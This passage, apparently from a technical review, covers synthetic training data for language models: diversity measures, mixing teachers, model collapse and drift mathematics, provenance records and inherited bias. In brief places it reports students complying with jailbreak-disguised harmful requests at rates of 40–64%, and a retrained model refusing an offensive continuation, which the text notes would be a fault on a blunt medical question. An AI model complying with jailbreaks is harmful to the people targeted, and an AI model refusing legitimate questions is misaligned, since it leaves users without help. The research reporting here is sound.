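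As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes, the computation required grows with the cube of n, so for a large dataset the developer has to work with samples. The score also depends on the similarity measure. With ordinary embeddings, which mostly follow topic, 850 questions on different illnesses would get a high score even if every one began "Hi! I've been having". Nonsense would also score as very diverse. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) addresses this by including ratings of each item's quality in the score.

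### Varying the prompt

The oldest common remedy is to ask for different attributes each time. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), Yu, Zhuang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write training texts for topic classifiers. A simple prompt asked only for, say, a news article about the federal budget. Their method, AttrPrompt, also set a subtopic, length, style and location, drawn at random from lists that ChatGPT had proposed and people had selected.

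With the simple prompt, a classifier placed 68% of the news articles in North America and 0.7% in Africa. Varying the location largely corrected this. The texts also became less alike. For imitation Reddit posts, the average similarity between two posts on the same topic fell from 0.82 to 0.47, though for real posts it was 0.26. The table shows how accurate classifiers were after training on each kind of text:

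| Texts | Simple prompt | Varied attributes | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Product reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| Technical questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

The gains of 6 to 10 points come partly from the extra information that the lists of subtopics and products give the classifier about each class. But accuracy usually fell when Yu and colleagues held a single attribute fixed and varied the others, which suggests that variety also mattered.

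Varying attributes can also introduce wrong labels. ChatGPT suggested "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" as a subtopic for the class "economy", but that subtopic fits "international business" just as well. Removing such ambiguous values raised accuracy on product reviews from 61.7% to 66.1%, half of the method's total gain there.

The same approach works for rewriting. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, rewrote French medical web pages to train a small model that reads medical text. An earlier method asked the teacher for a genre and an audience together, which tends to produce the same few pairs. Huang and colleagues had the teacher list genres and audiences separately, combine them into plausible pairs and pick one at random. They also varied the number of abbreviations and the register, from formal prose to the telegraphic style of clinical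 notes. On a scale from 0 to 100 that spreads out the differences between models, their rewrites scored 97.6, the original pages 50.4 and the earlier method's rewrites 27.5. Their prompts also asked for denser medical vocabulary and forbade invented facts, so variety is only one possible reason for the higher score. The choice of teacher mattered at least as much, since the same prompts with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.4.

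For the informal medical questions, the developer could vary the patient's age, how much background the asker gives, whether the question is about the asker or a child, and the spelling. The values should come from the logs, in realistic proportions, so that the set varies in the same ways as real questions.

### Using several teachers

Each teacher model has its own tendencies, so mixing teachers should dilute them. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people. They replaced the answers with ones from either a single Llama model or four models from different families, using small, medium and large teachers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the resulting datasets and measured each student's perplexity on human answers it hadn't seen. Perplexity is exp(−average log probability per token), so a lower value means the student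 predicts human writing better.

| Who wrote the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small teacher | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Four small teachers | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| One medium teacher | – | 5.86 |
| Four medium teachers | – | 4.42 |
| One large teacher | – | 5.71 |
| Four large teachers | – | 4.86 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Students trained on data from four teachers did better every time than those trained on data from one, but data from people worked better than data from any number of models. With one small teacher, both students became worse at predicting human text than they had been before training. However, the single teacher and the student were always Llama models, and the 8B student in the second row was learning from its own answers. The gain from four teachers could therefore come from including models other than Llama, and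 a single Qwen or Gemma teacher might have done as well. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from that of other differences between them.

The students' own writing changed less than their perplexity did. With four teachers, the 8B student repeated itself less within an answer, but its answers were no less similar to one another. Neither student's answers became more varied in meaning with four teachers.

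The effect of mixing teachers on safety depended on the teachers' size. The 70B student went along with 64% of harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak prompt after training on one small teacher, and 40% after training on four. With large teachers, it went along with 30% after training on one and 51% after training on four. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but haven't tested, that strong teachers refuse in different ways and so give the student conflicting examples.

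Combining several teachers with varied prompts may work better than using either alone. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) used both to generate social media comments, then ran them through a standard pipeline for cleaning pretraining data. Comments generated this way and real comments survived the cleaning at the highest rates.

### More sources and fewer copies

Using more source texts is often the simplest way to increase variety. One rewrite each of 850 exam questions covers 850 medical problems, while ten rewrites each of 85 questions would cover only 85. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) supports rewriting sources rather than generating text without them. Its method rewrote posts from an online forum to remove toxic content, and the rewrites were slightly more varied than the originals, by both n-gram overlap and embeddings. Conversations that a model generated without sources were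 much less varied.

Deduplication removes any remaining repetition. A program can delete exact copies first, then compare n-grams or embeddings to find near-copies and keep one text from each group. The developer has to choose the similarity threshold carefully where small differences matter. The message about a rash that fades under a glass differs by one word from the message about a rash that doesn't, and a program that treats them as duplicates would delete one of a pair that the developer made on purpose.

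Zhu (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, found that highly diverse generated data harmed a student model. Moderately diverse data helped when labelled data was scarce, as long as the generated data stayed close to the real distribution.

### When strict filtering reduces variety

A filter can only remove examples, and it rarely removes the same share of each kind. Suppose 250 of 1,000 source texts are hedged, and the teacher overstates 60% of the hedged texts and 20% of the others. A perfect judge of certainty would reject every overstated rewrite, leaving 100 hedged texts and 600 others. Each remaining rewrite is faithful, but the hedged share has fallen from 25% to 14%. Although the filter was meant to prevent a loss of hedging, the student would be trained on a smaller share of hedged texts than the sources contain.

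Quality scores have a similar effect if the judge prefers tidy writing. The judge may score "headache 3 days worse lying down" lower than a full sentence with punctuation, and a strict threshold would then remove the style the developer set out to add.

*SPARQ* (2025) compared ways of filtering generated mathematics problems, using training sets of equal size. Selecting for quality helped on test problems similar to the training ones, and selecting for variety helped on unfamiliar ones. Choosing a varied set of skills and then the best problems for each skill did best on both at nearly every training set size. The developer can likewise set a quota for each topic and style and keep the best rewrites within it, instead of applying one threshold to everything.

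Counting rejections separately for each group also helps. If the judge rejects 10% of the questions about medicines but 50% of those about mental health, the developer can have the teacher retry the rejected ones, as NVIDIA did with its translations, or have people write them. Lowering the threshold for the mental health questions would keep more of them, but it would also let through more bad rewrites.

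## Mixing rewritten with original data, and repeating the process

The hypothetical developer's 850 rewritten pairs bring the training set to 20,850, so rewrites make up only 4% of the whole set but 85% of the 1,000 informal medical questions. In pretraining, synthetic text can make up close to half of the corpus, as it did in the K2 Team's. How much synthetic text is safe depends partly on whether the developer rewrites data once or repeatedly, with each new model learning from text the last one wrote.

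### Mixing once

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The researchers measured each trained model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on 15 collections of English text.

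Students trained only on rewrites learned no faster than students trained only on web pages. With one third rewrites and two thirds web pages, they reached the same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at large data budgets. This doesn't make the model 5 to 10 times better. Kang and colleagues describe loss as

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however much data there is, and B and β depend on the mixture. If β were 0.3, ten times as many tokens would only halve the part of the loss that training can remove. At large budgets, a small improvement in loss therefore saves a great many tokens.

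Models trained only on the generated textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. Mixing one third textbooks with web pages gave a lower loss than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds textbooks the loss stayed higher. This is another reason to rewrite existing pages instead of generating text from a few keywords.

The web pages in these experiments were unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from rewriting acting as a quality filter. Kang and colleagues compare the Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering. A comparison with well-filtered pages would show how much of the 5-to-10-fold saving remains.

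### Choosing the share

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 of the models to find the best share of synthetic text. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% for small models and budgets to 30% for larger ones, and for textbooks it was often below 5% at small scales. The 30% figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. In the main experiments, mixes with one third and two thirds rewritten text gave similar results, so the exact share doesn't seem to matter much.

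Niklaus and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results with 60% to 80% rewritten text, but they measured benchmark scores instead of loss. Loss is measured on every token of ordinary text, including the slang, odd formatting and scraps of other languages that rewriting often removes. Kang and colleagues found, for example, that Danish and Turkish words raised the loss when they were common in the test text but rare in the training text. Benchmark scores depend only on whether the answers are right, and the questions often look like the rewrites. Adding more rewrites can therefore keep raising benchmark scores after the loss has started to get worse. The two groups also rewrote different pages with different prompts, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

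A developer should choose the share of rewritten data using a measure that fits the product. For example, an assistant that has to understand terse, misspelled messages needs low loss on such messages as well as good benchmark scores.

With a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, a mix with two thirds rewritten text became slightly worse than a mix with one third as the student models grew. Rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher were better than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter teacher was no better for questions and answers and worse for Wikipedia-style text.

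### How repetition reduces variety

Kang and colleagues tested only one round. To see what repetition can do, suppose that a text's formality is a single number, normally distributed in the original data with variance σ². A model fits a normal distribution to the formality of n texts by maximum likelihood, then writes n new texts with formality drawn from that distribution. The next model is fitted only to the new texts.

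The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n values from their own mean. That mean is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is, which lowers the result by σ²/n on average. The expected variance after one round is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

and after t rounds it is

(1 − 1/n)^t σ²

With 100 texts per round and 100 rounds, this is 0.99^100, so about 37% of the variance remains.

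The usual correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, doesn't solve the problem. It keeps the variance averaged over many runs at σ², but only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. In the median run, about 36% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 as the rounds continue.

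Rare kinds of text disappear first. If a kind of text makes up a share q of the data, a sample of n texts misses it entirely with probability (1 − q)^n, and no later model in this loop can recover it. Informal medical questions were 0.75% of the developer's original data, so a sample of 200 would have a 22% chance of missing them all. A sample of 20,000 would almost never miss them, but it could easily miss a kind of question that occurs only once or twice.

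At the size of real training sets, sampling alone therefore reduces the overall variety very slowly. With a million texts per round, ten rounds would remove only 0.001% of the variance. Faster losses must have another cause, such as a model that can't represent the data well or a generation method that favours the most probable wording.

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on generated text with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set. They then trained the next model on those continuations, repeating the process for up to nine rounds. With no original articles after the first round, performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. By round nine, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When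 the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance worsened only slightly. They also trained that version for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain some of the difference.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This would make the text less varied even with unlimited data. They also replaced all or nearly all of the data every round and never checked the output, which few developers would do on purpose.

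### How repetition builds up drift

Repetition can also move the whole distribution in one direction. Suppose that each round of rewriting makes a text more formal by an amount b, and let d be the average drift of the training set from the original data. A model trained on this set writes with a drift of d, and the next round of rewriting adds b. If a share s of the new training set is original data, with no drift, the average becomes

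(1 − s)(d + b)

The drift stops growing when this equals d, which happens at

d = (1 − s)b / s

Without original data, s is 0 and the drift grows by b every round. Any fixed share of original data puts a limit on it:

| Original share | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0b | 5.0b | 20.0b | None |
| 10% | 0.9b | 3.7b | 7.9b | 9.0b |
| 30% | 0.7b | 1.9b | 2.3b | 2.3b |
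| 50% | 0.5b | 1.0b | 1.0b | 1.0b |
| 70% | 0.3b | 0.4b | 0.4b | 0.4b |

Developers have to calculate these shares separately for each kind of example. Original data makes up 96% of the hypothetical developer's training set but only 15% of the informal medical questions. If each new version of the assistant rewrote the other 85% of those questions again, drift within them could reach 5.7b, and an average over the whole set would hardly show it.

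The calculation assumes that each model exactly reproduces the average of its training data and that b stays the same, but real biases can change with repetition. A text can't keep getting more formal for ever, and in Belem and colleagues' scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. The drift also builds up only if each round starts from the previous round's output. If a developer starts from the original texts every time, the drift stays at (1 − s)b, however many versions of the assistant there are.

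### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most experiments on collapse discard the old data each round, while text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Each model wrote as many stories as the original dataset contained, and the researchers either replaced the old data with these or added them to it. The loss on test stories rose each round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

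The accumulating models were also trained on more data each round, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained the replacement models on equally large datasets made entirely of new synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old data mattered. Accumulation was less successful in a test with pictures of faces, where the error rose slowly and minor details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

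Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With replacement, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the new data in round i is only about 1/i of the total, so its random errors add to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the error is bounded. If the datasets are the same size as the accumulated ones but wholly synthetic, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i, and the total grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

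The proof relies on random errors that average out to zero. A constant bias b does not average out. If all the old data stays in the set and each round adds an equal amount of new text, the drift after t rounds is

b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1))

This also grows like a logarithm, reaching only 4.2b after 100 rounds, compared with 100b for replacement. Accumulation therefore limits drift well over any realistic number of rounds, but does not prevent it entirely.

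Developers who keep their old web crawls roughly meet the main condition. A quality filter that prefers tidy, model-written text would weaken the protection by removing older human text. The experiments are also weak evidence about the loss of rare kinds of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories.

### Why more data may not remove the error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that a single round can do lasting damage. They study linear regression with a fixed share p of synthetic data and show that the error stops falling at some level, however much data the developer adds. That level is proportional to

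p² × (squared mismatch between the synthetic and the real data)

The drift calculation gives the same result. After one round, the average drift is (1 − s)b, or pb, and its square is p²b².

The paper is best known for claiming that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. "Collapse" here means that larger training sets eventually stop helping, not that the model starts writing nonsense. With 1% synthetic data (p = 0.01), the remaining error is p² times the squared mismatch, or a ten-thousandth of it. With one third synthetic data, it is about a ninth. Whether either amount matters depends on the size of the mismatch and of the other errors.

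Kang and colleagues say their results contradict some of these claims, because adding rewrites lowered the loss and their fitted curves predict that it would stay lower with unlimited data. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differs from the test distribution as synthetic. By that definition, ordinary web pages are synthetic too if the test consists of encyclopedia articles or medical questions. Web pages and rewrites then both differ from the test distribution, and a mixture can differ less than either does alone. The developer's exam questions are further from what users type than good rewrites of them would be, so adding the rewrites should reduce the difference. The theory is therefore a reason to make rewrites resemble real use, but it doesn't imply that developers should avoid them.

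In theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues find that synthetic data generally harms larger models more when the mismatch is large, at least until the models have about as many parameters as training examples. Kang and colleagues likewise found in experiments that larger students tolerated less synthetic data.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show that changing the order of the training data can remove the limit. In their set-up, which is close to relabelling, a biased teacher writes the answers for real inputs. Training on a random mixture leaves the same error, proportional to p². If the student trains on all the synthetic data first and then on the real data, the error goes to zero as the amount of real data grows. The synthetic data then affects only the starting point of the second stage.

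In the simplest case, with a single number to learn, the synthetic stage helps exactly when

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

where θ is the true value, w₀ is the student's starting point, δ is the teacher's bias, σ² is the variance of the random errors in its labels, and M is the number of labels. The left side is the expected squared error after the synthetic stage and the right side is the squared error before it. More labels shrink σ²/M but leave δ² unchanged, so no number of labels can make up for a teacher that is further from the truth than the student already was.

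Li and Zou saw the same pattern in small experiments with images and Wikipedia text. But finishing with original data is good advice only if that data resembles real use. If the hypothetical developer trained on the rewrites first and then on the original 20,000 pairs, the student might forget some of what it learned from the rewrites, because the original pairs have the gap. The last stage should contain informal questions from real users, with good answers. Contrary to what the theory suggests, some developers use synthetic data later in training. Kang and colleagues mention that Meta has used synthetic reasoning data in a stage after pretraining to teach the student the teacher's way of reasoning.

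### Information from outside the loop

A loop can improve a model only if something new enters it. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work this out for a very simple language model that estimates how often each token follows a given context. Let R_t be its expected squared error in round t, n the number of examples per round, and α the share of fresh original data, which no earlier model has seen. Then

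R_t = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² R_{t−1}

With large n and 10% fresh data, the error settles at 5.3 times R₀, the error of the first model. With 50% fresh data, it settles at 1.3 times R₀. If n grows without limit from round to round, the error falls to zero for any fixed share of fresh data, α, above zero.

They prove that without fresh data, no estimate made from a model's output can beat the best estimate the first dataset allows, even if the developer keeps all the old data, because the output contains no information about the world that wasn't in the first dataset. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots. Its perplexity rose steeply when they trained it only on its own output, but changed little when they added that output to the earlier data. Including a constant share of fresh plots seems to have improved perplexity, though the paper gives that share as a quarter in one place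 and three quarters in another.

The proof assumes that the model writing the new data has no information from outside the first dataset, but a teacher model that rewrites web pages has usually been trained on far more text. The result applies better to a developer who uses each version of a model to write training data for the next.

Checking the output can also add information. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers a model that generates answers with random variation and a verifier that accepts only those close enough to the truth. Suppose the model's answers are too high by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the verifier accepts answers within 0.5 of the truth. It accepts about 13% of them, and these are too high by only about 0.01 on average. A model trained on them is much less biased than the one that wrote them. If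 the developer repeats this with a strict enough verifier, the effect of the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

A stricter verifier leaves fewer examples to learn from, so it isn't always better. If the answers vary little, it also tends to accept only the cases that the model already gets right, so the next model learns little about the others. When the developer retrains only some of the parameters, as is common with large models, making the verifier stricter can first lower the error and then raise it.

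Sheen and Zhou assume a verifier that measures errors exactly. Tests for code and answer keys for arithmetic come close. A language model that judges medical answers does not, and any bias it shares with the teacher can persist.

Developers also train on text from each other's models, as the developers of Motif 3 did with NVIDIA's collection. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw these relationships as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. A source is stable if it never changes, like a fixed set of human text or a model that nobody retrains. They prove that a group of models collapses if its members learn only from each other and not from a stable source. Any model that learns from that group also collapses, even if it learns from human text too. Collapse here means that a model's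 error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

Large developers still train on a great deal of human text, so they probably avoid the conditions for this kind of collapse. But if many developers use the same unchanging teacher model, all their student models can learn its mistakes, even though the errors won't grow without limit.

### Rewriting one text a hundred times

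Drift can also build up without any training. In the game of broken telephone, people whisper a message from one to the next and it comes out garbled. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, always starting from the latest version. One text began as a news item about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The driver was fined. With Llama 3.1 8B and Thai, it changed as follows:

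| Round | What the text reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | The driver's fine, with damage to a car worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A $50,000 fine for a bus that a large rock had fallen from |
| 50 | $50,000 in compensation for a bus that a rock had hit, and an explosion |
| 100 | $50,000 in compensation for a small car that a rock had hit, and an explosion |

The researchers measured accuracy by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each claim in the new version against the original. With Llama, news articles lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French, and with a Mistral model, more than five times as fast. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less text in some languages than in others. When each round used four other languages and two models took turns, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

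Mohamed and colleagues also asked the models to rephrase 30 news articles while keeping the full meaning. Accuracy fell, as it had in translation, and it fell fastest when three models took turns. Using several teachers may add variety to a dataset, but when they rewrite the same text in turn, each may change its meaning.

A stricter prompt slowed the loss, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature near zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at 1.0 accuracy kept falling. We would expect accuracy to stabilise if the text reaches a wording that returns unchanged after translation into French and back. That wording can still be wrong, and Belem and colleagues found that switching off random sampling made changes in certainty worse.

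These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may lose less per round. Few developers would rewrite a text 100 times, but a text can easily go through three or four rounds if one company publishes it after several rewriting steps and another company rewrites it again.

### Rewriting from the original and keeping records

The simplest protection is to rewrite from the original every time. If the hypothetical developer wants a question to be both informal and in Spanish, they can request both in one prompt, with the exam question as the source. If a better teacher comes out next year, the developer should start again from the exam questions instead of revising the existing 850 rewrites. The style examples in the prompt should still come from the logs, not the mixed set of 1,000, because most of that set is the old teacher's imitation of how patients type.

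This is possible only if the developer keeps the originals and records where every example came from. For each rewrite, the record should contain its source, the teacher and its version, the prompt, and the number of times a model has rewritten it. With these records, the developer can calculate the share of original data for each kind of question, save the human examples for the last stage of training, and remove one teacher's output if it turns out to be flawed.

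It is much harder to identify model-written text afterwards. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that if a detector wrongly rejects a share e₁ of human texts and misses a share e₂ of model-written ones, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if human and model-written texts follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that the distance is 0.2 and the detector rejects 10% of human texts. It must then miss at least 70% of the model-written ones. Used on a half-and-half mixture, it would raise the human share only from 50% to 56%. As models get better at imitating people, the distance shrinks and detection gets harder.

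A whole collection gives more evidence of synthetic text than a single text does. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection on the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict each text. It compares these scores with those of text from before language models were widely used. The combined score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a held-out family of models. But legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so each field needs its own threshold. The researchers' simplest method for setting thresholds flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, but a better method largely corrected this.

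In their small fine-tuning test, the synthetic text didn't reduce accuracy, so they couldn't show that removing it helps. Removing too much also risked doing harm. A tool like this may help check a collection from an outside supplier, but it can't replace a developer's own records. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies that build and deploy language models share information about where text comes from, since no single company can trace everything on the web.

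The developer also needs a test set written entirely by people and set aside before any rewriting begins. If the test set contains rewrites, it drifts along with the training data, and a student can score well for sounding like its teacher. The questions should come from the logs, including enough informal medical questions to score separately, and clinicians should write the answers. The developer should not rewrite any of this text or use it as examples in a prompt. Paying people to write new questions is less reliable, because Wu and colleagues note that model-written text has turned up even in paid annotators' work. The developer can test every new version of the assistant on the same questions. If the loss on informal medical questions rises while the overall score holds steady, the rewrites are probably moving away from what patients type.

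## Biases and errors that synthetic instruction data gives the trained model

The hypothetical developer's assistant could get better at answering informal medical questions but worse in ways a medical test set doesn't measure. It might write longer answers, treat men and women differently, or repeat the teacher's mistakes as facts. To learn whether the teacher-written pairs caused such a change, the developer has to compare several versions of the same student.

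### What would count as evidence

To find out whether synthetic data changed a model's behaviour, the developer needs to train the same student with and without that data. Testing the model before and after training isn't enough, because training on almost anything can change a model, as the mathematics training did to the safety-pretrained models.

A further control separates the teacher's influence from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The student answers the same prompts as the teacher, and the developer trains one copy of the student on its own answers and another on the teacher's. Let S₀ be the student's score on some measure before training, S_own its score after training on its own answers, and S_teacher its score after training on the teacher's. The total change is

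S_teacher − S₀ = (S_own − S₀) + (S_teacher − S_own)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on these prompts, and the second is the effect of having another model write the answers. A large second bracket can show that the student inherited something from the teacher only if the student's score moves towards the teacher's, and sometimes it moves away.

The control is imperfect because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes it little. Some of the second bracket could therefore come from learning any unfamiliar text. Training another copy on answers written by people would help test this.

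### Neutral prompts, changed habits

In 2024, Shimabucoro and colleagues made this comparison with the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, which are everyday requests not chosen to bring out bias or toxicity. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, answer the prompts, then trained each model on its own answers or on the other's.

To measure toxicity, they gave each model 300 offensive openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. The score is the toxicity of the worst continuation of each opening, averaged over the openings. For social bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In the questions scored here, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model that keeps choosing the stereotyped answer scores above 0. The bias scores below are averages over six categories, such as age, gender and religion.

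| Student and measure | Before | Own answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answer length in tokens | 197 | 191 | 330 |
| Mixtral, answer length in tokens | 148 | 134 | 346 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 71.7 | 64.4 | 77.2 |
| Mixtral, toxicity | 65.2 | 71.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, social bias | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Mixtral, social bias | 11.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 |

Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length after it trained on Llama's. Shimabucoro and colleagues write that Llama's answers also doubled in length, but their figures show a rise of 68%. Training on their own answers made both models' answers slightly shorter, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase. Simple copying doesn't explain it either, because Llama's answers grew to 330 tokens after it learned from a model that averaged 148 tokens on the same test questions.

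Fine-tuning Mixtral on Llama's answers raised its toxicity score by 21.3 points, compared with 5.9 points when it was fine-tuned on its own answers. With Llama's answers, the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation rose from 70% to 99%. Mixtral ended up more toxic than its teacher, since Llama itself scored only 71.7. Citing earlier work, the researchers suggest that models forget some of their safety training during fine-tuning. Toxicity rose in five of the six student-teacher pairs they tested, which included Llama 2 13B as a student of both teachers.

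A developer can't predict a student model's social bias just by measuring the teacher's, because the student's bias often moved away from the teacher's. Mixtral moved towards Llama, the less biased of the two, but Llama also became less biased after learning from Mixtral, and so did the 13B model overall. In another pair, the 13B model's bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it trained on answers from the 7B model, which scored 5.7.

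The students' judgements moved towards the teacher's more consistently. When asked which of two answers was better, students agreed with their teacher up to 13.2% more after training on its answers. Mixtral's agreement with human judges fell from 67% to 57% after it learned from Llama, while Llama's rose from 52% to 56% after it learned from Mixtral. Both students also came to favour answers from the teacher's model family by a few points, though the starting model still influenced their choices more than the data did. Training a student on a teacher's answers therefore makes it a less independent judge of that teacher's rewrites.

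Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed most of this. Llama's average over seven tests of reasoning and common sense rose by 1 to 2 points. Mixtral's fell by 4.6 points when it was trained on output from the weaker Llama and by 0.9 when it was trained on its own.

### Selecting the answers to learn from

If a student picks up habits from the answers, the developer can choose answers with better habits. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this active inheritance. For each prompt x, they collected several candidate answers y′, scored each with a function f, and kept

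ŷ = argmax f(x, y′)

as the training answer. When they wanted less of something, such as toxicity, they kept the answer with the lowest score. The function can be any program that returns a number, and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's internal probabilities.

The fair comparison is with a student trained on answers picked at random from the same candidates. These results used candidates from five models:

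| Student and measure | Before | Random choice | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, length in tokens | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| Mixtral, length in tokens | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Llama 2 7B, variety of words | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Mixtral, variety of words | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral, toxicity | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Selecting for length had almost no effect beyond that of random selection. Mixtral's answers grew by 173 tokens when the longest answers were selected and by 155 with random selection, while Llama's answers ended up shorter than with random selection. The gains in variety were moderate. For toxicity, selection made a difference of about 30 points, and random selection didn't help Mixtral at all.

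Some of the improvement in toxicity may be specific to the kind of prompt or the scorer used, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and the same automatic scorer, Perspective API, selected the answers and graded the students. The researchers also warn that selecting for one property can change others that nobody is measuring. In one of their examples, the retrained model declined to continue an offensive opening. This lowers toxicity, but it would be a fault if the model did the same with a blunt medical question.

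The developer could have the teacher write ten answers to each of the 850 informal questions, then discard those that fail the factual checks and keep the shortest that still contains the necessary advice. This requires generating ten times as many answers, which is feasible for a set this small.

### Data prompted to be biased

In the gender experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to identify people's professions from 3,600 short biographies. The original data was split evenly between men and women, and the share of synthetic biographies in the set was varied between 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Llama wrote the synthetic biographies itself, so the experiments show how a model's own biases feed back into it. They are weaker evidence about models trained on another model's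 text.

Most of the data came from prompts designed to bring out bias. Six of the seven kinds of gender prompt specified a person's sex, culture or name, or compared two people. One prompt described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". The results therefore show what biased data can do, and data from ordinary rewriting prompts may do less harm.

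After training on the mixtures, the model classified men's biographies more accurately and women's less accurately, whichever prompt had produced the data. Li and colleagues say this widened the gap between the majority and minority groups. But in their charts, accuracy is roughly 84% to 87% for women and 80% to 82% for men, so the gap in accuracy narrowed. The gap in recommended salaries did widen, because salaries rose for both sexes but more for men.

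The cultural experiments used survey questions about values, which Llama answered in the role of people from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. The trained models generally scored higher on tasks only loosely related to bias, such as detecting spam or vulgar language, when synthetic data made up 10% or 20% of the training set. On tasks that involve recognising prejudice or insults, their scores fell even at small shares of synthetic data and kept falling as the share grew. Negative adjectives became more common in stories about characters with Arabic names at shares of 20% and 50%, but rarer in stories about characters with Spanish names.

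Li and colleagues suggest that a little biased data helps the model generalise. Their experiment can't show whether the bias helped or whether any extra variety would have had the same effect, because every cultural prompt specified a culture or used a name associated with one.

### What happened with neutral prompts

The seventh gender prompt, a neutral one, asked only for a 100-word biography of someone such as a dentist, which is the closest of the conditions to ordinary practice. The researchers then had the trained model pick the best candidate for a job from eight names, one man and one woman from each of four cultures, and told it that all eight had similar qualifications. Training on the neutral data led to larger disparities than training on any of the deliberately biased data, in favour of Spanish names and against Arabic ones.

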